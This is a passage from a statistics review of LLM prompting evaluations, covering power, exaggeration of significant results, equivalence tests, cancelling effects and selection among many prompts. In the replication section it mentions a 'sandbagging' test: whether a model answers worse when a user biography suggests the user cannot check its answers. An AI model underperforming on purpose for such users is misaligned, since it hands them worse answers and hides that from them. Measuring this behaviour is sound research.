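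Sampling several answers to each question can partly compensate for having few questions. With 198 questions and these variances, Miller calculates that going from one answer per question to ten reduces the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to about 7.5. Unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6, because more answers do not reduce ω².

### Evidence that experiments are too small

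Card and colleagues gave the first broad evidence that experiments in natural language processing often have too little statistical power. They collected 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers that used GLUE, a benchmark made up of several language tasks. The papers claimed an improvement on the best previous result in 57 of these comparisons. Card and colleagues then estimated the minimum detectable effect for a new model compared with the best one available in May 2020.

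| Dataset | Test items | Minimum detectable effect | Average reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical reported improvement was well below what the test could reliably detect. Card and colleagues suggested that researchers consider no longer using MRPC and SST-2 to compare models. They estimated that only 46% of the comparisons that reported an improvement had at least 80% power. Most of the papers had not published a significance test or the answers needed to run one, so these estimates rely on a regression that predicts how often two models agree.

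Card and colleagues found the same problem in 117 comparisons in which people rated computer-generated text, 69% of which used 100 items or fewer. They found that the most common design, three raters and 100 items, would typically detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The models in this study are now very old, but the calculation depends on the number of items and the rate of disagreement. Many prompting studies also use fewer items than the test sets that Card and colleagues criticised. For example, Krazius and colleagues used 200 questions per dataset, which is closer to WNLI's 147 than to the thousands in MRPC or SST-2.

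### Why significant results from weak designs exaggerate

Low power also distorts significant results. With 200 items and 20% discordance, an observed gap must be at least 6.2 points to be significant. If the true gap is 2 points, every significant result in the right direction will show a gap at least three times the true one. Chance will also produce a few significant results that favour the worse method.

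In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call these Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors. The table shows how their calculated values depend on the true gap in a 200-item test with 20% discordance.

| True gap | Power | Average size of significant gaps | Exaggeration | Significant gaps with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6% | 7.5 points | 7.5 times | 19% |
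| 2 points | 10% | 7.6 points | 3.8 times | 5% |
| 4 points | 25% | 8.0 points | 2.0 times | 0.3% |
| 8.7 points | 80% | 9.8 points | 1.1 times | Almost none |

The average significant gap is 7.5 points when the true gap is 1 point and 8.0 when it is 4, so its size is a poor guide to the true gap. Papers that highlight only their significant gains will therefore make small improvements look large. Card and colleagues found similar exaggeration in a simulated test with 500 items, where one model is truly 2 points better and the two agree on 90% of the items. Power is about 25%, and significant results overstate the true gap by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, power rises to nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

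Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating these errors after a study as well as before it, using a guess at the effect size from outside the study. This avoids the circularity of calculating power from the observed effect, but the accuracy of the calculation depends on the accuracy of the guess. A reader who sees a significant gain of 8 points cannot tell from the result alone whether to divide it by 1.1 or by 7.5.

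*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* disputes that these quantities help researchers design studies or interpret results. It argues that sign errors matter mainly when researchers test against an effect of exactly zero, and that testing whether the effect exceeds some minimum size would be more coherent. For prompting, this could mean testing whether a method gains more than one point instead of whether it gains anything. Fewer trivial effects would pass such a test, but the estimates that passed would still tend to be too high because the test selects the largest ones.

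### Leaderboards with thousands of questions

Even large benchmarks can have too few questions to detect the gaps between models on a leaderboard. Kotawala calculated how many questions a paired test would need to detect the gaps on two public leaderboards with 80% power, and called a gap unresolved if the benchmark had fewer. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 pairwise comparisons were unresolved. These were all seven gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten between 2 and 5 points, while every larger gap was resolved. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were unresolved.

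An unresolved gap can still be significant. Two models differed by 0.46 points on HellaSwag's 10,042 questions, with p = 0.049, yet the benchmark had only about half the questions that Kotawala's standard requires. If the true gap were 0.46 points, a new question set of the same size would give a significant result about half the time. For a single comparison, "resolved" means that the gap is at least 2.80 standard errors, or equivalently that p is below about 0.005. Kotawala acknowledges that this label adds no information beyond the p-value, but finds it easier to interpret.

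When Kotawala accounted for the grouping of MMLU-Pro questions into 14 subjects, the number of unresolved gaps rose from four to six. The fourth- and fifth-place models differed by 6.6 points, which 432 independent questions would be enough to detect. But the lead came largely from particular subjects, so the requirement rose to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains. This is the effect of τ²/D, with subjects in place of datasets. The 13,621 figure applies only if the extra questions come from new subjects, because more questions on the same 14 would help much less.

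Some recent studies report the minimum detectable effect for their own results. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) observed a difference of 0.009 in a test with 172 observations, where the minimum detectable effect was about 0.033. It estimates that detecting a difference of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many observations. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how much the wording of a prompt changes the verdicts of language models used as judges, found that 36 of its 87 estimates were smaller than the minimum detectable effect. It therefore bases its main claims on pooled data.

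### Misusing power calculators

Many power calculators are designed for two independent groups, so researchers with paired data may be tempted to adapt the output. Kotawala shows how this can halve the required sample size. The example is a comparison of two models with accuracies of 65% and 60%, whose right and wrong answers have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the paired difference is

0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40 − 2 × 0.3 × √(0.65 × 0.35 × 0.60 × 0.40) = 0.327,

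and detecting the 5-point gap with 80% power takes 2.80² × 0.327/0.05², or about 1,028 questions.

The shortcut starts from Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, which is 0.103 here. Dividing 2.80² by h² gives 736. Multiplying by 1 − 0.3 to allow for the correlation gives 515 questions, half the correct number. A study of that size would have a power of about 51% instead of 80%.

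The figure of 736 is the wrong starting point because it is the sample size for comparing one group with a fixed value, which includes the random variation of only one model's score. The difference between two scores includes the variation of both, so the starting point should be 2 × 2.80²/h², or 1,471. Multiplying that by 0.7 gives 1,030, almost exactly the right answer.

Kotawala reports that Cohen's 1988 formula, G\*Power and the R package pwr return a required sample size of 736, while the Python package statsmodels returns 1,471. The claim about the first three is doubtful, because the standard formula for two independent groups already includes the factor of two. *Agentic Scaffolding* gives 393 per group for h = 0.20, which matches the formula with that factor. Kotawala does not claim that the mistake appears in any published evaluation.

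Researchers can check a sample-size calculator by entering h = 0.20 with 80% power and a two-sided threshold of 0.05. If it returns about 393 per group, multiplying its results by one minus the correlation gives a good approximation of the number of items a paired comparison needs when the gap is small. If it returns about 196, the same multiplication gives half the number needed. Using the expected number of discordant items directly is safer than this conversion.

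## What does a non-significant main effect show?

RAG's average lead over zero-shot prompting across the six datasets had a p-value of 0.14, so the data rule out neither a true lead of zero nor a large one. The observed lead was 3.8 points, so a true lead of 7.7 points would fit the data as well as a true lead of zero.

People often conclude more from a non-significant main effect than it shows. They say that prompting has no effect, that the methods are equivalent, or that later studies can ignore the choice of prompt. If a result is significant on one model but not another, they say the method works only on the first.

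### Comparisons that nobody tested

Krazius and colleagues' finding of "no significant differences" applies only to each dataset's best configuration and its runner-up, or both runners-up if two tied.

| Dataset | Best | Runner-up | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary Math QA | RAG, 300 | RAG, 200 | 0.5 |
| Logical Fallacy Detection | RAG, 300 | Few-shot, 200 | 0.5 |
| Navigate | Few-shot, 300 | Few-shot, 100; few-shot, 200 | 2.0 |
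| BoolQ | Zero-shot | RAG, 100; PE2, 300 | 0.5 |
| Social IQA | PE2, 100 | RAG, 300; PE2, 300 | 0.5 |
| Fact Checker | Three-way tie | No test | |

Four of the eight tests compare two versions of the same method. Zero-shot prompting appears only on BoolQ, where it came first.

The top two of ten configurations will usually be close in accuracy, whether or not the methods differ. Even if RAG had raised accuracy on arithmetic by 30 points with every pool of examples, the test would have compared two versions of RAG.

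RAG's 11.5-point gain over zero-shot prompting on arithmetic was not tested. It is very likely significant, at least before correcting for multiple comparisons. It would be significant under an exact McNemar test if one method was right and the other wrong on about 125 or fewer of the 200 questions. Even if the two methods' successes were independent, that number would be only about 97.

Krazius and colleagues carefully limit the result in their abstract to the highest-performing configurations. But their advice to choose a method to suit the task assumes that method and dataset interact, which none of the eight tests examined.

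### A replication of five techniques

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tried to reproduce the effects of five published prompting techniques:

- **Chain-of-thought prompting** adds "Let's think step by step".
- **ExpertPrompting** gives the model the role of an expert.
- **EmotionPrompting** adds a phrase such as "This is very important to my career".
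- **Re-Reading** repeats the question.
- **Sandbagging** adds a biography of a very educated or very uneducated user, to see whether the model answers worse when the user seems unable to check it.

They ran the experiments in June 2024 on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. Newer models have since replaced all six. Because many benchmark questions contain errors, they picked 150 error-free questions by hand from each of five reasoning benchmarks. Each technique therefore has 30 cells of 150 questions, one for each combination of model and benchmark. They set the temperature to zero and used χ² tests to compare each technique with the unmodified prompt.

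| Technique, all models and benchmarks | Average change in accuracy | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 0% | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| ExpertPrompting | +1% | 1.57 | 0.21 |
| EmotionPrompting | +1% | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Sandbagging, educated user | −1% | 1.64 | 0.20 |
| Sandbagging, uneducated user | −1% | 1.24 | 0.27 |

(The χ² for EmotionPrompting is more consistent with a change of about 0.3 points than with the 1% reported in the paper.) Re-Reading was the exception, with significant gains on the two Llama models.

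These pooled results are much more informative than those for single cells. The largest gain from chain-of-thought prompting in any cell was 8.67 points, for the larger Llama model on CommonsenseQA, with p = 0.14. The reported figures imply the model answered 95 of the 150 questions correctly with the original prompt and 108 with chain-of-thought. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −2 to +19 points, so this cell's result is compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

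The test was also weaker than it needed to be. Both prompts used the same 150 questions, but the χ² values match an ordinary unpaired test. The same gain would have been significant under an exact McNemar test if the two prompts' results differed on at most 37 questions (about a quarter), which is plausible for one model. But this was the largest gain in 30 cells, so luck probably contributed to it.

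Pooling all the cells gives 4,500 answers with each prompt. The 95% interval for the effect of chain-of-thought prompting therefore extends at most about two points to either side of the estimate, whatever the average accuracy was. Vaugrante and colleagues cite an average improvement of 35.93% from the original study of this technique, but their own data rule out anything close to that for these models and kinds of question. The interval is approximate because it ignores the pairing and treats the six models' answers as independent, although all six answered the same 750 questions. It also doesn't cover other models or benchmarks.

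Even when the average effect is precisely estimated at zero, individual cells can have real effects that cancel out. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the larger Llama model's accuracy on StrategyQA by 11.33 points (p < 0.05) but raised its accuracy on CommonsenseQA. These are the lowest and highest of 30 cells, and with a standard error of about five points per cell, chance alone would typically put the lowest and highest about 20 points apart. The results therefore neither establish that real effects cancel out nor rule it out.

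The two prompts may also have produced more similar responses than their names suggest. GPT-4o wrote an average of 531 characters with the original prompt and 931 with chain-of-thought, so it often gave more than a bare answer even without the instruction to reason step by step. Its accuracy differed by 0.01% between the two prompts. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that developers had trained newer models to reason step by step by default, and that older models such as GPT-3 did benefit from the instruction.

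They set out to show that the original claims were "either wrong or not generalizable". The pooled result is good evidence that the large gains from chain-of-thought prompting did not carry over to these models, but it is not evidence that the original measurements were wrong.

### Testing for equivalence

A non-significant difference can't establish that two methods are equivalent, because a small enough study will find no significant difference between almost any two methods. Researchers can test for equivalence directly by choosing a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and testing the null hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. They can claim equivalence within that margin only if they reject this hypothesis.

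The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). One test checks whether the difference is above the lower limit of the margin, and the other checks whether it is below the upper limit. The methods count as equivalent if both tests are significant at the 0.05 level. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in one tail.

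Two comparisons calculated from the table by Krazius and colleagues show how this differs from an ordinary test. Both use the gap between a method and zero-shot prompting on each of the six datasets.

| Compared with zero-shot | Average gap | Standard error | p (difference from zero) | 90% interval | Inside a 2-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE2, 300 | −0.5 points | 0.34 | 0.20 | −1.2 to 0.2 | Yes |
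| RAG, 300 | +3.8 points | 2.19 | 0.14 | −0.6 to 8.2 | No |

Neither method differs significantly from zero-shot prompting. With a margin of two points, PE2 passes the equivalence test and RAG does not. The data on RAG are inconclusive because they are compatible with both no gain and a gain of eight points. A difference can also be significant but too small to matter. For example, with more datasets, PE2's half-point loss might become significant and still fall well inside the margin.

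The PE2 result is less certain than it looks. Its six gaps range from −1.5 to +1.0 points, or one to three questions per dataset. If the two prompts disagreed on 10% of questions, the choice of questions alone would give the gaps a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The observed standard deviation is 0.84 points, and with 10% disagreement, six gaps this close together would occur less than 2% of the time. Either the two prompts answered almost the same questions correctly, or the gaps are close together by luck and the interval is too narrow.

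The individual answers would settle this. For a claim about similar questions from these six datasets, the 90% interval depends on the number of discordant items among all 1,200:

| Discordant items | 90% interval for PE2's gap |
|---|---|
| 36 (3%) | −1.3 to 0.3 points |
| 120 (10%) | −2.0 to 1.0 |
| 250 (21%) | −2.7 to 1.7 |

So PE2 is equivalent to zero-shot prompting within two points only if the two prompts' results differed on fewer than about 10% of the questions. This is possible, since the results of the two few-shot prompts on Navigate differed on only 3%.

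### Choosing the margin

The two-point margin here is only an illustration, chosen after the results were known, when it is easy to pick a margin that fits an interval from −1.2 to 0.2. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, deals with this problem by reporting the smallest margin that each result would have satisfied. It calls this margin an exclusion bound and does not claim equivalence. In these terms, the six datasets exclude an average difference of more than 1.2 points for PE2 and more than 8.2 points for RAG. The study treats one of its own results, which had a bound of 0.427 standard deviations from 33 observations, as inconclusive rather than as evidence of no effect.

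The choice of margin also needs a reason. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses three points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, partly because this is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set its margin at five percentage points in advance, because the groups of models it compared differed by 30 to 48 points. Both also report results for other margins, so readers who prefer another margin can check whether the conclusion holds. For a prompting method, the margin could be based on the extra cost. If a longer prompt is worth paying for only when it adds at least two points, the margin is two points.

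*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports equivalence within five points, but elsewhere uses five points as the threshold for an effect. It acknowledges that its equivalence result is therefore compatible with an effect of that size. The test also uses only three run-level averages per condition, although each condition had 5,000 individual results. The researchers could not pair these results because they had not recorded which ones belonged together.

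Establishing equivalence usually takes a lot of data. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many questions it takes to show that a compressed model, a version that needs less memory, is as accurate as the original. If the two disagree on a proportion π of questions and the margin is m, the formula is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × π/m².

With 12% discordance, the median in Singh's data, a two-point equivalence margin requires 1,855 questions. Singh gives the power as 80% if the true difference is zero, but it is 60%, because both one-sided tests have to succeed. Reaching 80% power means replacing the normal quantile 0.842 with 1.282, which raises the requirement to about 2,570 questions. With 200 questions and 10% discordance, the smallest margin a study could use with 80% power is 6.5 points.

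Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, and none had a numerical margin for equivalence set in advance. Singh also found that in 128 of 145 comparisons where both versions had exactly the same accuracy, they got different questions right. Two prompts with equivalent average accuracy may likewise fail on different questions, so they aren't necessarily interchangeable.

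### Opposite effects can cancel

The main effect of prompting can be zero even when the choice of prompt matters for every model. The scores in this table are invented.

| Accuracy (%) | Zero-shot | Chain-of-thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, dataset 1 | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Model A, dataset 2 | 70 | 72 | +2 |
| Model B, dataset 1 | 75 | 68 | −7 |
| Model B, dataset 2 | 80 | 75 | −5 |
| Average | 71.25 | 71.25 | 0 |

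If chain-of-thought prompting raises model A's average accuracy by six points and lowers model B's by six, the main effect of prompting is zero (F = 0, p = 1). Concluding that prompting makes no difference would lead to wrong advice for users of both models.

Testing the interaction between method and model is the natural safeguard, but it hardly helps in such a small grid. Model A's gain exceeds model B's by 17 points on the first dataset and 7 on the second, an average of 12 points with a standard error of 5. This gives t = 2.4 and, with one degree of freedom, p = 0.25. With the same standard error, the two models' gains would have had to differ by an average of about 64 points to reach p = 0.05.

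If the researchers drop the interaction because it is not significant, the interaction makes up 81% of the error term in the main-effects ANOVA.

The individual answers could be enough to detect the interaction without new data. Suppose each score comes from 200 questions and the two methods differ on 20% of them. The 12-point difference between the models then has a standard error of 3.2 points and z = 3.8. That would be strong evidence of an interaction for these two models on similar questions, but not on new datasets.

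Effects can also cancel out across questions. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that being polite to a model sometimes raised and sometimes lowered its performance, and that it was hard to predict which would happen on a particular question. An average over many questions would hide most of these differences.

### Dropping the prompt from later experiments

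Researchers often pilot several prompts, find that none is clearly best, and use a single prompt from then on. Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, a study of the words "this" and "that" in English and Chinese. In a typical question, two people stand at opposite ends of a table with three plates of fruit on it. One says "Eat that plate of fruit", and the model has to say which fruit remains. The options are the fruit near one person, the fruit near the other, the fruit in the middle, or all of the above.

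The pilot compared five prompting methods on 20 questions, using five models, two languages and three runs, for a total of 3,000 answers. The researchers reported no significance test. They described the differences between methods as small, inconsistent and within the variation between runs, and concluded that prompting style was "not a major determinant" of the results. For the main study they chose a refined zero-shot prompt, which adds an instruction for formatting the answer and asks for a brief reason.

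The average differences were small, but the differences for individual models were not. The table shows how often four of the models chose "all of the above". Each percentage comes from 60 answers.

| "All of the above" (%) | English, zero-shot | English, refined | Chinese, zero-shot | Chinese, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.3 | 68.3 | 43.3 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 41.7 | 36.7 | 58.3 | 41.7 |
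| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.7 | 6.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.3 | 68.3 | 43.3 | 53.3 |

Refining the prompt changed the share by between −17 and +20 points, but the average change was only +0.6 points. For the same model and language, the share varied by up to 25 points across all five prompting methods.

These differences could partly be noise. GPT-5.1's 20-point increase has p = 0.03 if all 60 answers are independent, but the answers come from three runs of the same 20 questions, and the increase is the largest of eight changes. The pilot is therefore too small to show whether prompting matters.

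The choice of prompt could affect the conclusions because the share of "all of the above" answers is central to the study. People almost never chose this option, and Wang and colleagues treat the models' frequent use of it as evidence that the models do not understand the contrast between "this" and "that". The finding that models choose it more often than people seems reliable, since even the lowest share in the table is well above the human one. Comparisons between models are less reliable because, in English, the refined prompt gave Claude and GPT-5.1 their highest shares of the five methods but gave Gemini its lowest.

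More data do not solve the problem if the analysis averages over the wrong factor. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight models on 1,886 questions about implied meaning, such as irony and indirect requests. It used three prompting methods: zero-shot, chain-of-thought, and theory-of-mind prompting, which asks the model to consider what the speaker thinks or intends. Each method was worded in three ways, giving about 136,000 answers in total.

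Across all three methods, the version had no significant effect (p = 0.81). It also didn't interact significantly with the language of the questions or with whether the model came from a Chinese or an English-language developer. Cao and colleagues therefore included the version in their main analyses only as an additive covariate, which allows one version to give higher scores than another, but only by the same amount for every method. When they tested each method separately, the wording did matter.

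| Accuracy (%) | Version 0 | Version 1 | Version 2 | p for wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 65.18 | 64.99 | 65.26 | 0.77 |
| Chain-of-thought | 65.79 | 66.35 | 64.84 | below 0.001 |
| Theory-of-mind | 66.84 | 66.83 | 68.45 | 0.006 |
| Average | 65.94 | 66.06 | 66.18 | 0.81 |

Version 2 was the worst wording for chain-of-thought prompting and the best for theory-of-mind prompting, so the two effects largely cancel in the average. This is unsurprising, because the same version number refers to different instructions in the two methods, so a main effect of version has no clear meaning here.

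The additive covariate does little harm in the analyses by Cao and colleagues that use only zero-shot prompts, where the wording hardly mattered. It also barely changes the average difference between methods, because every method used each version equally often. But a later study that used p = 0.81 to justify testing a single version could get very different results depending on which version it chose. Theory-of-mind prompting beats chain-of-thought by 0.5 points with version 1 and by 3.6 points with version 2.

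### Significant on one model but not on another

If a method raises accuracy significantly on one model but not on a second, it doesn't follow that the method works only on the first. Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern explained why in a 2006 paper, using the example of two studies that estimate effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first effect is significant (z = 2.5, p = 0.01) and the second is not (z = 1.0, p = 0.32). But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, which gives z = 1.1 and p = 0.29, so there is little evidence that the two effects differ.

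To support a claim that a method's effect depends on the model, researchers need to test the difference between the differences:

z = (gain on model 1 − gain on model 2)/√(SE₁² + SE₂²).

Comparing a method's gains on two models tests the interaction between method and model. If both models answered the same questions, it is better to compare the gains question by question, because they may not be independent. If the gains are independent and have equal standard errors, the standard error of their difference is 1.41 times as large as either. A study just large enough to detect a five-point gain on one model will therefore often miss a five-point difference between two models' gains.

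Vaugrante and colleagues concluded that Re-Reading "seems replicable for the Llama 3 models only". It significantly improved accuracy on both the smaller (χ² = 13.13) and larger (χ² = 19.4) Llama models. The largest gain among the other models was 2%, for Claude 3 Opus (p = 0.26). They compared which gains were significant but did not test whether the gains differed between models.

We can approximate the missing test from the χ² values. With 750 questions per model and accuracies between 60% and 80%, they imply gains of roughly 8 to 11 percentage points on the Llama models. Testing the difference between each of these gains and Claude's gives a z between 2.1 and 2.4 for the smaller Llama model and about 3 for the larger one. This is reasonably good evidence that Re-Reading helped the Llama models more than Claude, even though comparing p-values was the wrong way to establish it.

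The word "only" is harder to justify. Claude's gain has a 95% interval from about −1 to 5 points, which includes the 2.7% average gain that the original Re-Reading study found on GPT models. Re-Reading may well have a similar small benefit on models other than Llama.

A claim that an effect has vanished needs the same care. *ReasonLab* (2026) tested eight prompting techniques on ten datasets and reports that "the effect disappears" on four models with built-in reasoning. One technique lowered accuracy by 2.95 points, and the others differed from direct prompting by at most 0.51 points, with p-values of 0.17 or more. The small gaps are better evidence for this claim than the p-values. If the 0.51-point gap is the one with p = 0.17, its 95% interval extends to only about 1.2 points, so any average effect on similar models and datasets is probably small. Checking whether it is smaller than the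 effect on models without built-in reasoning requires subtracting one group's gain from the other's.

### A carefully worded null result

*Memory Canonicalization* tests a way of storing notes about a user that several language models may later read. One step rewrites ambiguous notes to make their meaning explicit. The researchers expected this step to make different models agree more about the facts. Agreement rose from 0.730 to 0.739 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.46).

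They report that their hypothesis "is not supported by this pilot at this sample size", and do not claim that rewriting has no effect. They give the 95% interval for the change, from −0.014 to 0.033, so readers can see which effects remain possible. The corresponding 90% interval would exclude changes of 0.03 or more in either direction, but they did not set an equivalence margin in advance and do not claim equivalence.

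They offer two explanations without choosing between them. The improvement may be real but too small to detect with 172 notes, as their power calculation suggests. Or ambiguous wording may not be the main reason models disagree, in which case rewriting the notes would help little no matter how many they tested. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because they did not measure how much the models disagree for reasons unrelated to wording.

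## What does a significant difference show when many prompts and comparisons were tried?

A test at the 0.05 level has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference between two equally good methods. That figure applies to one comparison chosen in advance. With m independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^m,

which is 23% for five tests, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100. Comparing two wordings of a new method with a baseline on five datasets and two models already takes 20 tests. Such tests usually share questions or a baseline, so they are not independent and the true chance is somewhat below 64%, but it is still far above 5%.

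Krazius and colleagues compared ten configurations on six datasets, which allows 270 pairwise comparisons, 45 per dataset. If all ten were equally good and someone tested every pair on every dataset, up to about 13 comparisons would come out significant by chance.

Researchers can also select results before running any significance test. They may try several wordings, models, datasets or accuracy measures and report only the combination that worked best. Their p-value then doesn't account for the fact that they chose the comparison after seeing the results.

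### The best of several equally good prompts

If 11 equally good wordings of a prompt are tested on a finite number of questions, some will score higher than others by chance. The highest of 11 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.59 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring wording will appear on average about 1.6 standard errors better than it is. If each wording had a true accuracy of 75% and was tested on its own 200 questions, the standard error would be 3.1 points and the top score would be on average 4.9 points above the true accuracy.

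Wordings are normally tested on the same questions, which makes the best prompt's lead smaller because a hard set of questions lowers every score. If each pair of wordings is discordant on a proportion π of n questions, the relevant standard error is √(π/(2n)). The table gives the best prompt's expected lead over an equally good baseline on 200 shared questions.

| Equally good prompts tried | Lead in standard errors | Lead with 10% discordant | Lead with 20% discordant |
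|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 11 | 1.59 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.0 | 5.6 |

If no wording truly differed from the baseline, the best of 11 would still significantly beat it about 15% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single wording fixed in advance. Low power also exaggerates the size of significant differences, even in a single comparison.

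RAG with 300 examples beat zero-shot prompting by 3.8 points, and picking the best of nine alternatives probably inflated that lead only modestly. If none of the nine were better than zero-shot prompting, the best of them would still lead by about 1.4 points by chance on 1,200 questions, assuming 250 discordant items.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured this kind of luck from real answers. They compared a starting prompt for detecting toxic comments with 36 alternatives, most of them written by automatic optimisers. They then resampled the test examples 4,000 times, with replacement, and calculated each prompt's gain over the starting prompt on every sample. They subtracted the gain that prompt had achieved on the actual test, so that no prompt had a real advantage, and recorded the largest of the 36 results for each sample. All prompts were scored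 on the same resampled examples, so the calculation allows for the errors they share.

The best of the 36 prompts gained 0.7 points on the whole test, against 0.8 expected by chance. On the harder measure that mainly interested the researchers, accuracy on whichever group of comments a prompt handled worst, the best prompt gained 1.9 points, against 2.7 expected by chance. On a different task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points in the worst group, against 1.4 expected by chance (p = 0.014).

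Selection could explain the gain on toxic comments but not the one on contradictions. But that second gain was specific to Gemma 3 12B. When Marchenko and Somov ran the two significantly better prompts on GPT-4o-mini, both significantly lowered accuracy on the same examples.

When many prompts are compared, the best one's score tends to overestimate how well it will do on new questions, a problem known as the winner's curse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, avoid this by choosing a prompt on some of the questions and measuring its performance on the rest. They repeat the split many times and average the results, so that the estimate doesn't depend on a single split.

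### How EmotionPrompt reached 115%

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 11 emotional phrases on six models and 45 tasks in the original study of EmotionPrompting, *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. They called the method EmotionPrompt and added the phrases both to prompts written by people and to prompts from APE, an automatic prompt generator. Their headline result was a relative improvement of 115% on the 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of difficult tasks scored from 0 for random guessing to 100 for a human expert.

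| BIG-Bench score, average of six models | No phrase | Average of 11 phrases | Best phrase | Gain from average phrase | Gain from best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written prompts | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 4.4% | 17.3% |
| APE prompts | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 118% | 213% |

The 115% is the average of the two gains in the last column. Li and colleagues picked the best phrase separately for each model, using the same scores they then reported.

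Vaugrante and colleagues criticised choosing the best phrase as cherry-picking. When they averaged over the phrases, the improvement was 4.42% on BIG-Bench and 2.58% over all the benchmarks. But selecting the best phrase explains only part of the drop from 115% to 4.42%, because the 4.42% matches the gain for the human-written prompts alone. For those prompts, the selection raised the gain from 4.4% to 17.3%.

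Most of the 115% comes from the APE prompts, for which even the average phrase more than doubled the score, though only from 2.39 to 5.20 on a scale of 100. A relative improvement is not very informative when the starting score is barely above random guessing. Two of the six models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, contributed about three-quarters of this rise.

In their replication, Vaugrante and colleagues drew a random emotional phrase for each question and found no significant improvement. Their result therefore applies to a typical emotional phrase, not the one that happened to score best. They left out "Are you sure?" because models tended to reply to it instead of solving the task.

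A later study of emotional language also found little effect. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a sentence expressing the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before each question. Across six benchmarks and three models, most changes in accuracy were close to zero, and no emotion helped consistently. The researchers then trained a small network to pick an emotion for each question, which gave more reliable gains. Choosing an emotion this way is also selection, but the network learned from training questions and its gains were measured on separate test questions, so the winner's curse doesn't apply.

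### Wording as a sampled factor

Researchers can test a prompting method only through particular wordings, so wording is a random factor in any claim about the method itself. Each wording belongs to one method, so a comparison of two methods with V wordings each has 2(V − 1) error degrees of freedom for wording. If each method has only one wording, the comparison has zero, and researchers cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of its wording.

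The *PILAPS* study of implied meaning tested three wordings of each prompting method. Over tens of thousands of answers, theory-of-mind prompting beat chain-of-thought prompting by an average of 1.7 points. A t-test comparing this gap with the variation between wordings gives t = 2.5 with four degrees of freedom (p = 0.07). The study is therefore good evidence that these three theory-of-mind prompts did better than these three chain-of-thought prompts, but weaker evidence that theory-of-mind prompting is better in general.

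Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, tested 61 prompts in 15 categories on ten models answering multiple-choice questions about images and videos. Some prompts changed accuracy by as much as 15%. The size of such a range depends on which prompts are included, and some of these were deliberately unhelpful, such as one that tells the model to act as a careless student.

The variation within a category matters more when comparing methods. Its median standard deviation was 0.78 points, while repeated runs of the same prompt varied by less than 0.3. If researchers test two methods with one wording each, a standard deviation of 0.78 adds a random error of about 1.1 points to the gap between them, and repeating the runs does not reduce this error. Using three wordings of each method would reduce it to about 0.6.

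Part of the 0.78 may come from the choice of questions. If two wordings are equally good in general but exactly one of them is right on 18% of 1,500 questions, their scores will vary by about this much. The differences are real for the questions in the benchmark, but other wordings might score higher on a new set.

The result also depends on the wording of the baseline prompt. On one benchmark, GPT-4o scored 53.5% with the simplest prompt and averaged 57.8% over all the prompts, leaving out the most extreme. On another benchmark, a small open model, InternVL2.5-1B, scored 50.0% with the simplest prompt and averaged 43.6%. A researcher who compared almost any new prompt with the simplest one would probably report a gain on GPT-4o and a loss on the small model.

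### The Wharton Prompting Science Reports

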